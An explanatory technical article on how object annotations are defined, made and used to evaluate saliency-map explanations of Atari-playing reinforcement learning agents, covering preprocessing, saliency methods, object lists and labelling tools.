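# Ground-truth object annotations for evaluating explanations of reinforcement learning agents

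## Game-playing agents, explanations and object labels

An object annotation, or object label, records which pixels of a picture belong to which named object, such as the eight pixels that make up a ball or the sixty-four that make up a paddle. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, researchers use these labels to check explanations of what a trained program does. The usual explanation is a heat map laid over the game screen. The map doesn't identify objects, so somebody has to decide that a bright patch is "the ball", and a label records that decision independently of the map.

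Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program that plays the game is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation, here a picture of the screen, and picks an action, here a joystick move. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. After each action the agent gets a reward, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) defines as the change in the game score. In Pong, the agent moves the right paddle against a computer-controlled left paddle and has six actions to choose from (Farama Foundation, *Pong* documentation).

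Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. With a common discount of 0.99 per step, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won now. The discounted sum of future rewards is called the return. Agents learn to estimate it in two forms, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ under the current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy.

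Deep reinforcement learning computes these quantities with a neural network of several layers. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues takes in the picture and outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent plays the action with the highest value. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studies an actor-critic agent instead. Its network has one output per action (the actor), which a last step converts into probabilities, and one extra output that estimates the state value (the critic).

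A heat map explains one particular number, so the choice of output matters. Suppose a DQN gives 0.90 for "up", 0.88 for "stay" and 0.87 for "down". Nearly all of the 0.90 reflects how good the position is, and only a few hundredths bear on the choice of "up". Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, warn that evaluations of such maps should take this ambiguity into account. With an actor-critic agent, one can at least draw separate maps for the actor and the critic.

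### One frame, from the emulator to the network

The emulator, the software that imitates the console, draws 60 frames per second. Each frame has 210 rows of 160 colour pixels, and the game keeps its current state in 128 bytes of memory. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* documentation lists the screen and the memory as alternative observations. Mnih and colleagues deliberately gave their agent only the screen, so its input never included the bytes that store the ball's position, but an annotator can still read those bytes to label the frame.

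The network does not get the raw frame either, only a converted version. One widely used conversion is *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, from Stable-Baselines3, an open library of learning algorithms. It first repeats the chosen action for four emulator frames (the frame skip). It then merges the last two by taking the higher value at each pixel, because some Atari objects flicker and a single frame might miss them.

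The next step converts the colours to grey levels. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard formula, $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$. This conversion can give similar grey levels to colours that look very different on screen. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) built a version of Pong with two balls, one near-white (236, 236, 236) and one yellow (255, 255, 0). A person can easily tell them apart, but their grey levels are 236 and roughly 226 out of 255.

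Next the code shrinks the whole frame to 84 by 84 pixels. Each new pixel averages a patch about 1.9 screen pixels wide and 2.5 tall, so a ball two pixels wide and four tall shrinks to about one pixel by one and a half, and the pixels at its edge are part ball, part background. Finally the code stacks the last four processed frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that frames are stacked because a single frame does not show which way the ball is flying or how fast, but cautions that the stack is only a short memory. With a frame skip of four, the stack draws on eight of the last sixteen emulator frames, which span about a quarter of a second of play.

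So the observation is a block of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 grey values, and a label describes the agent's input only if it is put through all the same steps as the picture. These steps differ between papers, so the label has to match the version the agent uses. Mnih and colleagues originally shrank the frame to 110 rows by 84 columns and then cut out an 84-by-84 square around the playing area. This keeps the ball's proportions but moves it to a different row, and it can cut off the displayed score. Greydanus and colleagues halved the frame, cropped it to 80 by 80 and fed the frames in one at a time, relying on a memory layer inside the network to retain information from earlier frames. A ball at a given position on the screen therefore has different coordinates in each of these three inputs.

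### Three ways to compute a saliency map

A saliency map gives every input pixel a number for its importance to the agent's output. The method that needs the least computation uses the gradient. For an output $y$, say the Q-value of "up", it computes $\partial y/\partial x_p$ for each pixel $p$, which measures how much $y$ would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives all 28,224 derivatives, and the map usually shows their absolute values. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this on agents for Breakout and Seaquest and got a lot of noise mixed in with the important features. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the results over several copies of the input with random noise added; Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies. Greydanus and colleagues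 object to measuring importance by the gradient at all, because the brightness change that would raise the output most may be a speckle that no game frame could contain.

Rosynski and colleagues got their steadiest maps from a variant called guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled the weights of image classifiers layer by layer and concluded that guided backpropagation partly redraws the input image, like an edge detector. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for game-playing agents. If the criticism holds, though, the map would outline the ball and the paddle however little the agent had learned about them, and it would closely match any labels of their positions.

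Greydanus and colleagues change the picture and watch the output. They blur the whole current frame $I$ to get a copy $A$, then mix the two with a bell-shaped mask $M$ centred on one spot:

$$\Phi = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the result is the original frame with one smeared patch. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the ball is still there but its position is vague. They run the network on both versions and define the saliency of the spot as half the squared distance between the two sets of action outputs, before conversion to probabilities. Doing the same with the critic's output gives a second map. To save time, they test only every fifth pixel in each direction, 256 spots on their 80-by-80 input, and enlarge the result to screen size. The bright area on the map is bigger than the object because the mask has a standard deviation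 of five pixels, much more than the width of a Pong ball, so a blur centred slightly off the ball smears it too.

Layer-wise relevance propagation leaves the picture alone and passes the output backwards. It starts with the value of the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to neuron $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons below contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The procedure repeats down to the pixels. It preserves total relevance, so the pixel values add up to the output that started the process, and we can measure what share of the total lies on the ball. The user chooses how to define a contribution, and different definitions give different maps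 of the same decision. For Atari, Beylier and colleagues count only positive contributions (activation times weight) in the upper layers. In the first layer they divide relevance in proportion to squared weight alone, so a pixel's brightness has no direct effect on that last step.

### Object annotations on a Pong frame

Beylier and colleagues define their labels as a mapping between input features and the objects chosen for a study. Each object $o$ has a set $P_o$ of the input features that belong to it. When the features are pixels, $P_o$ is a mask. The definition also allows other inputs. One of their test cases is a simulated human arm, where an "object" can be a single joint angle in a list of numbers.

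Pong has few things to label. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, a software package that lists the objects in Atari frames, count three moving objects (the ball and two paddles) and two display objects, the scores. Their record for an object holds a category, a position, a width and height, and a colour. Take a frame in which the ball is two pixels wide and four tall, with its top left corner at column 80, row 100, and the agent's paddle is four by sixteen with its corner at column 140, row 90. The same two objects then look like this in the four forms that annotations take:

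| Form | Ball | Agent's paddle | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre point | (81, 102) | (142, 98) | size and shape |
| Bounding box | corner (80, 100), 2 × 4 | corner (140, 90), 4 × 16 | shape within the box |
| Mask | a list of 8 pixels | a list of 64 pixels | nothing about location |
| Index of a non-visual input | entries 1 and 2 of the input list | entry 3 | the picture |

The last row describes a hypothetical version of Pong that gives the agent a list of coordinates (ball column, ball row, paddle row) instead of a screen.

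Pong draws the ball and the paddles as solid rectangles, so the box and the mask for each contain the same pixels. They differ for the scores, because a box around the digit 0 includes the hole in the middle. In games with aliens or ghosts, the difference affects almost every object. Comparing a centre point with a saliency map requires an additional rule. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, took the centres of game figures from ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that exposes every object's position. They drew a bounding box around each one and averaged the saliency inside.

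Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made early use of object regions to study a game-playing agent in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They ran relevance propagation on a Breakout agent at successive stages of training and summed the relevance on each object's pixels. Relevance grew first on the ball, then on the paddle. Individual heat maps could suggest this order, but plotting it as a curve requires summing relevance over a fixed region.

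### Why researchers wanted labels

Before object labels were used, and often since, researchers usually evaluated saliency maps by looking at them. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three games per agent, each 2,000 frames long, and noted what stood out. In Pong, they noticed that as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, "not even the ball". They suggested that the ball and opponent move deterministically, so the agent has little need to track them frame by frame. The idea is interesting, but readers cannot tell from the published frames how typical they are.

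Atrey and colleagues checked how common this kind of reasoning was by reviewing 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, the blur method, object saliency and attention saliency. Object saliency blanks out a whole detected object and measures the change in Q-values, while attention saliency comes from a layer built into the network. Eleven of the papers used saliency maps to support claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total.

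| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus. Forty also explained the behaviour, for instance by saying that an agent in a racing game recognises the time of day from the background colour and prepares for the next race. Only three came with further evidence. One of these added maps from more runs, and the other two altered the picture and observed the agent's response. The count covers only papers up to 2019 that cited one of the four methods, so it is not an estimate for the field today.

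Some of the claims could not be tested. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would count against this. They tested three claims of their own by altering the games, and they recommend stating claims in a fixed form that lists the salient objects, the representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the resulting behaviour. Object labels help with identifying the salient objects. If the ball's pixels are labelled in each of the 6,000 Pong frames, "not even the ball" can be replaced with a percentage that others can recompute.

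Location labels cannot show whether the Pong agent needs the ball, because they record only where each object is. That is different from a relevance label, which records whether a decision depends, or ought to depend, on an object. A dataset can have a perfect mask for every object in every frame and still contain no relevance labels.

In practice, it is easy to confuse a saliency map that falls on the objects with a faithful one, which shows what the agent's decision depends on. Beylier and colleagues used their masks to compare methods on two-ball Pong. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps each had more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation had more of it on the objects. They took this as support for making relevance propagation their main method. But a map that falls on the objects can still be unfaithful, because the agent may be responding to something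 in the background. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that saliency totals per object cannot establish whether the policy uses the object, and they add behavioural tests for that purpose.

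## What counts as an object

Someone has to decide which objects to label before a frame of Breakout can be annotated. The ball and the paddle are clear cases, but the wall of bricks could be one object or 108 (six rows of eighteen), and the number at the top of the screen may not be an object at all. These decisions affect every score computed from the labels, because saliency outside the listed objects either counts as background or is left out of the calculation.

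Delfosse and colleagues define objects as "small elements (relative to the agent) with which it can interact". A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man counts as an object. The maze counts as background, even though its walls limit where Ms. Pac-Man can go, and so do the walls that the ball bounces off in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues think this does little harm in Pong, where an agent can learn where the boundaries are, but they concede that an agent given only a list of objects may struggle with a maze. They left the maze out partly because the console's memory holds no description of it to read out. They considered writing one by hand but had not found a suitable format.

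The lists that come with their package don't follow the definition very closely. They include ladders in Donkey Kong and platforms in Kangaroo, which are fixed scenery, and a row of Breakout bricks, which is many times wider than the paddle. The Berzerk list leaves out the maze walls, even though touching one kills the player. The oddest omission is the pellets in Ms. Pac-Man. They are small and the player's goal is to eat every one, so they fit the definition about as well as anything could. The lists seem to depend at least as much on what the developers could extract with reasonable effort as on the definition.

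Beylier and colleagues drew up their own lists for four games:

| Game | Beylier and colleagues | Delfosse and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | ball, agent's paddle, bricks, agent's score | ball, paddle, rows of bricks, score, lives, player number |
| Pong | ball, both paddles, both scores | ball, both paddles, both scores |
| Space Invaders | agent, hiding spots, shots, aliens, agent's score | player, shields, bullets, aliens, satellite, score, lives |
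| Ms. Pac-Man | agent, ghosts, fruits, lives, agent's score | player, ghosts, fruit, lives, score |

The two lists match for Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. In Space Invaders, Delfosse and colleagues count the satellite as an object, while Beylier and colleagues treat it as background. Beylier and colleagues track the remaining lives in Ms. Pac-Man but not in Breakout, which also displays them. Neither list for Ms. Pac-Man includes the pellets, so a map that correctly showed an agent heading for the last few pellets would get no credit for it.

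Beylier and colleagues list what they call "task-relevant objects", so people have already judged what is relevant to the game before anyone labels a pixel. That judgement isn't a finding about any agent, and the labels still mark locations.

The list also affects which frames enter the analysis. Beylier and colleagues keep an input only if it contains every object on the list, so listing fruit excludes all Ms. Pac-Man frames without one. They mention a related problem in Space Invaders, where collecting frames can fail because an agent that has stopped shooting produces no frames with shots. Adding a rare object to the list therefore changes the shares of all the other objects, because it restricts the measurement to unusual moments of the game.

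### Walls, mazes and river banks

Leaving out the scenery would be harmless if agents could play just as well without seeing it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on screens with everything outside the objects' bounding boxes blacked out. In Ms. Pac-Man, these agents scored about 5,880 without seeing the maze, while agents that saw the ordinary grey screen scored 3,174. In River Raid, where the player's jet crashes if it hits the riverbank, agents scored 7,939 without seeing the banks and 7,849 with them.

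So far this supports treating scenery as background, but Blüml and colleagues also report contrary results from Linear River, a modified version of River Raid. In that version, agents that saw the ordinary screen scored 6,689, while agents that saw a masked screen scored only 2,904. Three other kinds of masking gave scores between 2,705 and 2,932. The masked agents had probably learned the course of the usual river from experience and could no longer tell where the banks were once the river changed. If so, the banks matter a great deal to the task, and the agents could do without seeing them only as long as the banks stayed in the same place.

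Even the Ms. Pac-Man result has limited bearing on saliency maps. It shows that an agent can learn to play well without seeing the maze, but an agent that does see the maze may still base decisions on it. If the object list left out the maze, saliency on the walls would count as misplaced.

People who use the lists for other purposes have run into the same gaps. In *Frog Soup*, Li, Hao and Fulop (2025) had the language model o3-mini play Frogger from the OCAtari object list instead of the picture. In Frogger, the player has at most 30 seconds to move a frog across a road and then a river into one of five home bays at the top of the screen. The list gave the position and size of the frog, cars, logs and turtles, but omitted the home bays, the border between road and river, the time bar, the lives and the score. The missing border is serious because the frog must avoid the objects on the road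 but land on those in the river. The water, which kills the frog, is not listed as an object. In one logged step, the model's output described the next safe zone as "likely a lily pad or bank".

Li and colleagues nevertheless consider the comparison with agents that see the screen fair. They point out that in Freeway, which they describe as a simplified Frogger, agents trained on object positions had performed on par with agents trained on pixels. This argument is not very convincing, because the player in Freeway guides a chicken across lanes of traffic, and a list of the chicken and the cars covers nearly everything that matters. Freeway lacks the river and bays found in Frogger. Researchers have to judge whether a list is complete enough for each game separately, even when games look alike.

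### Scores, lives and other displays

Atari games show the score, the remaining lives and similar information in a head-up display on the same screen as the action. The agent cannot touch any of these items, so they aren't objects by the definition above. Delfosse and colleagues still list them, as a separate group, and provide a switch to remove them. They think the display only gives additional information about how the player is doing, and that a learning agent should in principle be able to ignore it.

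That is reasonable for a score, but less so for some other displays. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen, shown by a bar on the screen. The submarine blows up if it surfaces too late. The bar is the only item on the object list that the agent can use to judge when to surface, so it belongs with the enemies and the divers rather than with the score.

The score is also worth keeping on the list, because early in training an agent may respond to things that have nothing to do with playing well. Beylier and colleagues found that in their custom Pong, the saliency of untrained agents fell first on the displayed scores and only later on the ball and the paddles. They could not have seen this if the score had counted as background.

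However, a display item can pick up saliency that belongs to its neighbours. In the same custom Pong, the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps gave the agent's score a larger share of saliency than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that these maps are less sharp, and that when the paddle nears the top wall, part of its saliency spills onto the score displayed there. A large share for the score could therefore mean either that the agent looks at the score or that the map is blurry and the paddle is near the top of the screen.

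### One wall or 108 bricks

The wall of bricks in Breakout can be divided into objects in several ways. Beylier and colleagues treat the bricks as one object, while Delfosse and colleagues list rows of bricks. Each brick could equally well have its own label, since the ball destroys them one at a time.

The choice makes a large difference to an attention profile, the list that gives each object its share of the saliency. Suppose a saliency map of the full wall has a total of 100 units, with 15 on the ball, 10 on the paddle, 8 on the score, 27 spread evenly over the bricks and 40 on everything else. The same map then gives these profiles:

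| | Bricks as one object | Six rows | 108 separate bricks | One brick object, plus background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Paddle | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| Score | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 8% |
| Bricks | 45% | 7.5% per row | 0.4% per brick | 27% |
| Background | not counted | not counted | not counted | 40% |

In the first column, the bricks have the largest share, almost twice that of the ball. In the second and third columns, the ball has the largest share and the bricks have the smallest. In the fourth, the background has the largest share, ahead of the bricks. The agent and the map are the same in every column, so a claim like "the agent attends mainly to the bricks" depends as much on the list of objects as on the agent.

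Comparisons between agents are more reliable, provided the list of objects stays the same. Beylier and colleagues report that DQN agents ended up with about 60% of their Breakout saliency on the bricks, while agents trained with two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, had about 20%. Splitting the wall into rows or single bricks would lower the share on each object, but the DQN agents would still have the larger total across all the bricks.

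Adding a background class is riskier, because agents can differ in how much of their saliency falls on the listed objects. For example, one agent might have 50 of its 100 units of saliency on listed objects, including 30 on bricks, while another has 90 of its 100 units on listed objects, including 36 on bricks. Without a background class, bricks get 60% for the first agent and 40% for the second. With one, they get 30% and 36%, so the order reverses. The gap between 60% and 20% would reverse only if the share of saliency on listed objects were more than three times as large for the A2C and PPO agents as for the DQN agents.

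The best grouping depends on the question. Treating all the bricks as one object is enough to find out whether the wall matters to an agent, but it can't show that the saliency falls on the two bricks next to a hole. Treating each brick as its own object would show that. However, if every object on the list has to be present, the first hit removes a brick and disqualifies every later frame until the wall is restored.

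Beylier and colleagues compared groupings in a simulation in which a virtual person steers a remote-control car with a gamepad. They labelled the same 100 observations at four levels of detail and computed one trained agent's profile at each level. The coarsest list had four objects: the person, the car, the target and the controller. The next split the person into muscles and skeleton. The third had fifteen objects, including the thumb, the forearm, the wheels and the ground, which the coarser lists did not cover. The finest labelled every geometric shape in the simulation.

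They then moved randomly chosen objects into the background, where any object left off a list ends up. This changed the profiles from coarse lists more than those from fine ones, probably because a coarse list divides the saliency among fewer objects, so each has a larger share. The result favours detailed lists, but Beylier and colleagues advise caution at the finest level, because the saliency map may not be sharp enough to separate neighbouring shapes.

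Objects that change state raise a similar question. In Frostbite, the player turns white ice blocks blue by jumping on them, and Delfosse and colleagues list white and blue blocks separately. In Pac-Man, the ghosts are dangerous until the player eats a power pellet, after which the player can eat them, but the list has only "ghost" for both states. An agent running away from ghosts and one hunting them could therefore produce the same profile, with a high share for ghosts.

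### Gaps, distances and speeds

Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. The tunnel may be the most important feature on the screen at that moment, but it consists of missing bricks. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* still treats it as an object, along with the ball and the paddle, but does not include the bricks. The paper compares the average relevance of an object's pixels with the average for the whole frame. Late in training, the relevance moved to the corners of the playing field, where the agent had learned to dig.

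Repeating this requires deciding which pixels belong to the tunnel. They are the same colour as the empty background, and they belong to bricks until the agent starts digging. A label that covers a fixed strip at the edge of the wall will mark bricks early in training and a hole later on. If the label covers only the pixels of destroyed bricks, there is no tunnel to measure until the agent has made one. The problem remains if the tunnel is left off the list of objects, because labelling the wall as a fixed rectangle counts the hole as brick, while labelling only the surviving bricks counts it as background.

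Some gaps are less awkward to count as objects. Delfosse and colleagues list water holes and tar pits as objects in Pitfall, and "empty blocks" in Gopher, a game in which a farmer defends carrots against a burrowing gopher.

Relations between objects are harder still. In Pong, a sensible agent would go by how far the ball is above or below its paddle, but no pixels represent that distance. If an agent relies on it, a saliency map can only highlight the ball and the paddle, as it would for an agent that responds to each of them separately. Speed is similar because it depends on how the ball's position changes across the four stacked frames. Once the saliency on all four balls is added up under the label "ball", the total doesn't show whether the agent uses the ball's speed or its position.

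Speed can be easy to label when the inputs aren't images. The simulated arm that Beylier and colleagues studied receives joint velocities and accelerations as separate numbers, so each can count as an object with its own share of the saliency. During training, saliency fell on the accelerations and rose on the velocities. Object masks alone can't be used to track saliency on the ball's speed in Pong this way.

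Beylier and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties. Their method depends on labels defined in advance. They write that this choice of abstraction can bias the analysis and may obscure relational features such as distances or velocities. They propose combining object profiles with explicit descriptions of relations, but leave that to future work.

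## How the labels are made

Once researchers have listed the objects, they have to find them in every frame. Labeling five objects by hand in the 6,000 Pong frames of Greydanus and colleagues would require up to 30,000 boxes, which at ten seconds each is more than 80 hours of work. Researchers therefore usually write a program that takes the positions from the picture, from the emulator's memory, or from the code of a game they wrote themselves.

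### Colour filters

Atari games draw many objects in a single flat colour, so a program can find the ball in Pong by looking for pixels of the ball's colour. OCAtari has a vision mode that works this way, using what Delfosse and colleagues describe as handwritten rules. A colour filter compares each pixel's red, green and blue values with an object's known colour and marks the matches. It then joins neighbouring matches into patches and draws a bounding box around each patch.

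In Pong, a colour filter returns both the opponent's paddle and the digits of the opponent's score, because they have the same colour. A rule about position separates them, since the digits are always above the playing field and the paddle never leaves it. A rule about size would probably work too, because the paddle is always four pixels by sixteen and no digit has that shape.

Rules like these need no training data, and anyone can check them by looking at the boxes on the screen, but somebody has to write them for each game. They stop working when an object changes colour, or when it touches something of the same colour and the filter detects both as one large patch. The filter has to run on the original colour frame, because converting it to grey can make different colours almost identical.

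A filter also separates objects by colour. This suits Frostbite, where OCAtari already lists white and blue ice blocks separately, but it would wrongly label a ghost as a different object when it turns blue for a few seconds.

### Outlines and colour ranges

Pierson, Ventura and Taylor (2021), in *The Atari Data Scraper*, ran into several of these problems while building a tool that records what an agent does during training. They wanted the positions of Ms. Pac-Man and the four ghosts at every step. Their first version ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, over the frame and joined the edges into outlines. It then searched each outline for the colours of the five characters and, when it found one, recorded the outline's centre as that character's position.

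The screen has so few pixels that the outlines sometimes had gaps. A single gap could merge Ms. Pac-Man's outline with that of a nearby wall, and her recorded position would jump away and then come back on the next step. For example, if she covers columns 70 to 79 and the wall next to her covers columns 80 to 119, the centre of the merged outline is at about column 95. The label "Ms. Pac-Man" is then in the middle of the wall, and any saliency there counts as hers. The jump would be easy to spot in a plot of her path, but in an average over thousands of frames it would only make the result slightly wrong.

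The second version drops the outlines and searches the whole frame for each character's range of colours. Pierson and colleagues first measured the colours with an eyedropper tool on screenshots, but such tools reported different values for the same colour on different devices, so they switched to reading the pixel values in code.

Searching by colour works most of the time because each of the five characters has its own colour. When Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pellet, all four ghosts turn dark blue, and the tool goes back to searching the outlines for four dark-blue ghosts. Even if it finds all four, their colour no longer shows which ghost is which. This is a problem for anyone who wants to follow one ghost through the game, but not for an attention profile with a single entry for "ghosts".

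Pierson and colleagues got the tool working for Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They think its biggest limitation is how it locates objects. Each new game needs its own "painstakingly calculated" colour ranges, and the important objects must have colours that appear nowhere else on the screen.

The tool also computes distances, which a mask can't record. It uses the positions to calculate how far Ms. Pac-Man is from each ghost, or how far the paddle is from the ball in Pong. Pierson and colleagues plotted the distance between the paddle and the ball each time the agent missed, and found that it shrank on average during training. A saliency map can't be scored against a distance, but computing the distance takes little computation once the positions are known, and researchers can store it with the frame as a separate label.

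### Templates

Some objects are easier to recognise by shape than by colour. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a small picture of each type of object by hand, called a template, and had a program slide it across the frame from left to right and top to bottom. At each position $(x,y)$, the program computes how similar the template is to the patch of the frame underneath it. They tried three measures of similarity and chose the normalised correlation coefficient, which in its standard form is

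$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum T'(x',y')\, I'(x+x',\,y+y')}{\sqrt{\sum T'(x',y')^2 \;\sum I'(x+x',\,y+y')^2}}$$

Here $T'$ is the template with its average brightness subtracted from every pixel, $I'$ is the patch treated the same way, and the sums run over the pixels of the template. The result is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated patch. The program records an object at each position where the result is high enough.

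For example, a template of four pixels with grey values 10, 10, 90 and 90 has an average of 50, and subtracting it leaves −40, −40, 40 and 40. A patch with the values 20, 20, 180 and 180 has an average of 100, which leaves −80, −80, 80 and 80. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 12,800, so $R$ is exactly 1, even though the patch is twice as bright as the template. $R$ depends on the pattern, not on overall brightness or contrast. This helps find an object that gets lighter or darker, but on a grey picture it can't separate two ghosts of the same shape.

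The method also works poorly on plain rectangles. If the template contains only the Pong ball, every pixel has the same value, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. The template would have to include some of the background around the ball, and even then it would match any other small rectangle of the same size and shape. The five games that Li, Sycara and Iyer chose (Freeway, River Raid, Space Invaders, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man) avoid this problem because they have many figures with distinctive outlines.

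An object that changes shape, however, may need a template for each appearance. Ms. Pac-Man opens and closes her mouth and faces in four directions, and a template of her facing left will match poorly when she turns upwards. When Li, Sycara and Iyer compared their matches with 100 hand-labelled images per game, every object the program detected was in the image, but it missed some.

The labels were meant mainly as an extra input for the agent. Each type of object had its own picture, with a 1 on every pixel of a detected object and a 0 everywhere else. A DQN variant scored 2,453 in Ms. Pac-Man with these pictures and 2,029 without them, but the gain in Freeway was only about 1%. The program detected objects only in the last of the four stacked frames. This gives the agent the objects' current positions, but a saliency map covers all four frames, so scoring the whole map would require labels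 for the other three as well.

### An explanation that needs the labels first

Li, Sycara and Iyer also used their matches to compute object saliency maps, one of the four kinds of map that Atrey and colleagues later reviewed. For each detected object $o$, they paint over it with the background colour, which gives an altered picture $s_o$, and run the network on both pictures. The object's saliency for the chosen action $a$ is

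$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

If moving right has a Q-value of 50 with a certain ghost on the screen and 58 without it, the ghost gets a value of −8. Li, Sycara and Iyer call an object "good" if its value is positive, because the agent's predicted reward is higher when the object is there, and "bad" if its value is negative. A gradient map displayed as absolute values doesn't show this distinction. They say the method takes $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ should be enough, since the original picture is the same every time.

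The labels limit the maps to objects that the program has detected. This makes the maps easier to read than gradient maps, which highlight only a vague region in the Ms. Pac-Man example. But a ghost that the templates miss has no saliency, however strongly the agent responds to it, and neither do the maze walls unless somebody makes a template for them.

This makes it pointless to score such a map by how much of its saliency falls on labelled objects. If the map and the score use the same labels, the score is always 100%, whether or not the agent is trained. A gradient map of the same agent might put most of its saliency on the background, but comparing the two scores would show only that the gradient method can assign saliency to the background and the label-based method can't.

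A missed object could also lead to a wrong conclusion about the agent. Li, Sycara and Iyer compared two Ms. Pac-Man agents, one with the extra object pictures and one without, on 1,000 situations from a human's game. The agents chose the same action in 98% of them. In one of the remaining situations, a ghost was just to the left of Ms. Pac-Man. The agent without object pictures went left, and its map highlighted a pellet beyond the ghost but not the ghost. Li, Sycara and Iyer concluded that the agent hadn't noticed the ghost. The map would have looked the same if the template matching had missed the ghost. That is unlikely here, because the other agent's map of the same situation highlights the ghost, so the program must have found it, but this check would not have been possible with only one agent.

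General segmentation models, which are neural networks that outline the separate regions of almost any picture, might remove the need for colour ranges and templates. Beylier and colleagues say they could combine one such model, Segment Anything, with attention profiles in future. The model doesn't name the regions it outlines, so a person or another program would still have to decide which one is a ghost. It was also trained on photographs, whose objects are very different from a ball of two pixels by four.

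### Reading the console's memory

Reading object positions from the emulator's memory avoids the problems of colour and shape. A game must track the ball to draw it, so the ball's position must be stored somewhere in the 128 bytes of memory, or at least be computable from them, though it is hard to find out where.

In March 2019, a user called ankesh asked on a forum for Atari hobbyists whether anyone had a list that matched memory locations to their meanings, for example that location 76 holds a character's horizontal position (ankesh, 2019, *ram bits info for atari 2600 games*). A forum member called SpiceWare pointed to a collection of memory maps, but added that the Atari 2600, unlike other consoles, has no registers for the positions of moving objects. The hardware provides two players, two missiles and a ball as moving objects. A game sets an object's horizontal position by triggering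 it when the television's beam reaches the intended column, and its vertical position by switching its graphics on for the intended lines of the picture. Programmers could store positions in whatever form suited this code, so there is no standard location or format, and someone has to work out each game's memory separately.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, or AtariARI. Hobbyists had already disassembled many of the games, turning the machine code on the cartridge back into readable instructions, and had added comments about what the instructions and memory locations do. Anand and colleagues used these comments to find the important variables and then verified them. They produced a table for each game that matches variable names to bytes in memory. The console's memory begins at address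 128, so a comment about address 169 refers to byte 41 in the emulator's list.

AtariARI looks up these bytes after every step and returns the names and values, with no change to the rest of the training code. It covers 22 games and about 300 variables, distributed very unevenly:

| Game | Agent's position | Small objects (balls, shots) | Other objects | Score, lives and displays | Miscellaneous |
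| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | 2 | 4 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Breakout | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Pong | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| River Raid | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The numbers count coordinates rather than objects. Each paddle in Pong has only one coordinate, its row, because it never changes column. The ten "other" coordinates in Ms. Pac-Man belong to the four ghosts and the fruit. In Breakout, most of the 31 miscellaneous variables record which bricks are still there. There are 108 bricks, so several must share a variable. This is possible because a game can use each of the eight bits in a byte as a separate on-off switch.

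In River Raid, for example, AtariARI gives the position of the jet and of one small object, but nothing for the enemy ships, the fuel depots or the river banks, so it can't be used to measure how much of an agent's saliency falls on the enemies. Anand and colleagues instead wanted to know whether a network's internal representation contains the game's variables, and a partial list is still useful for that.

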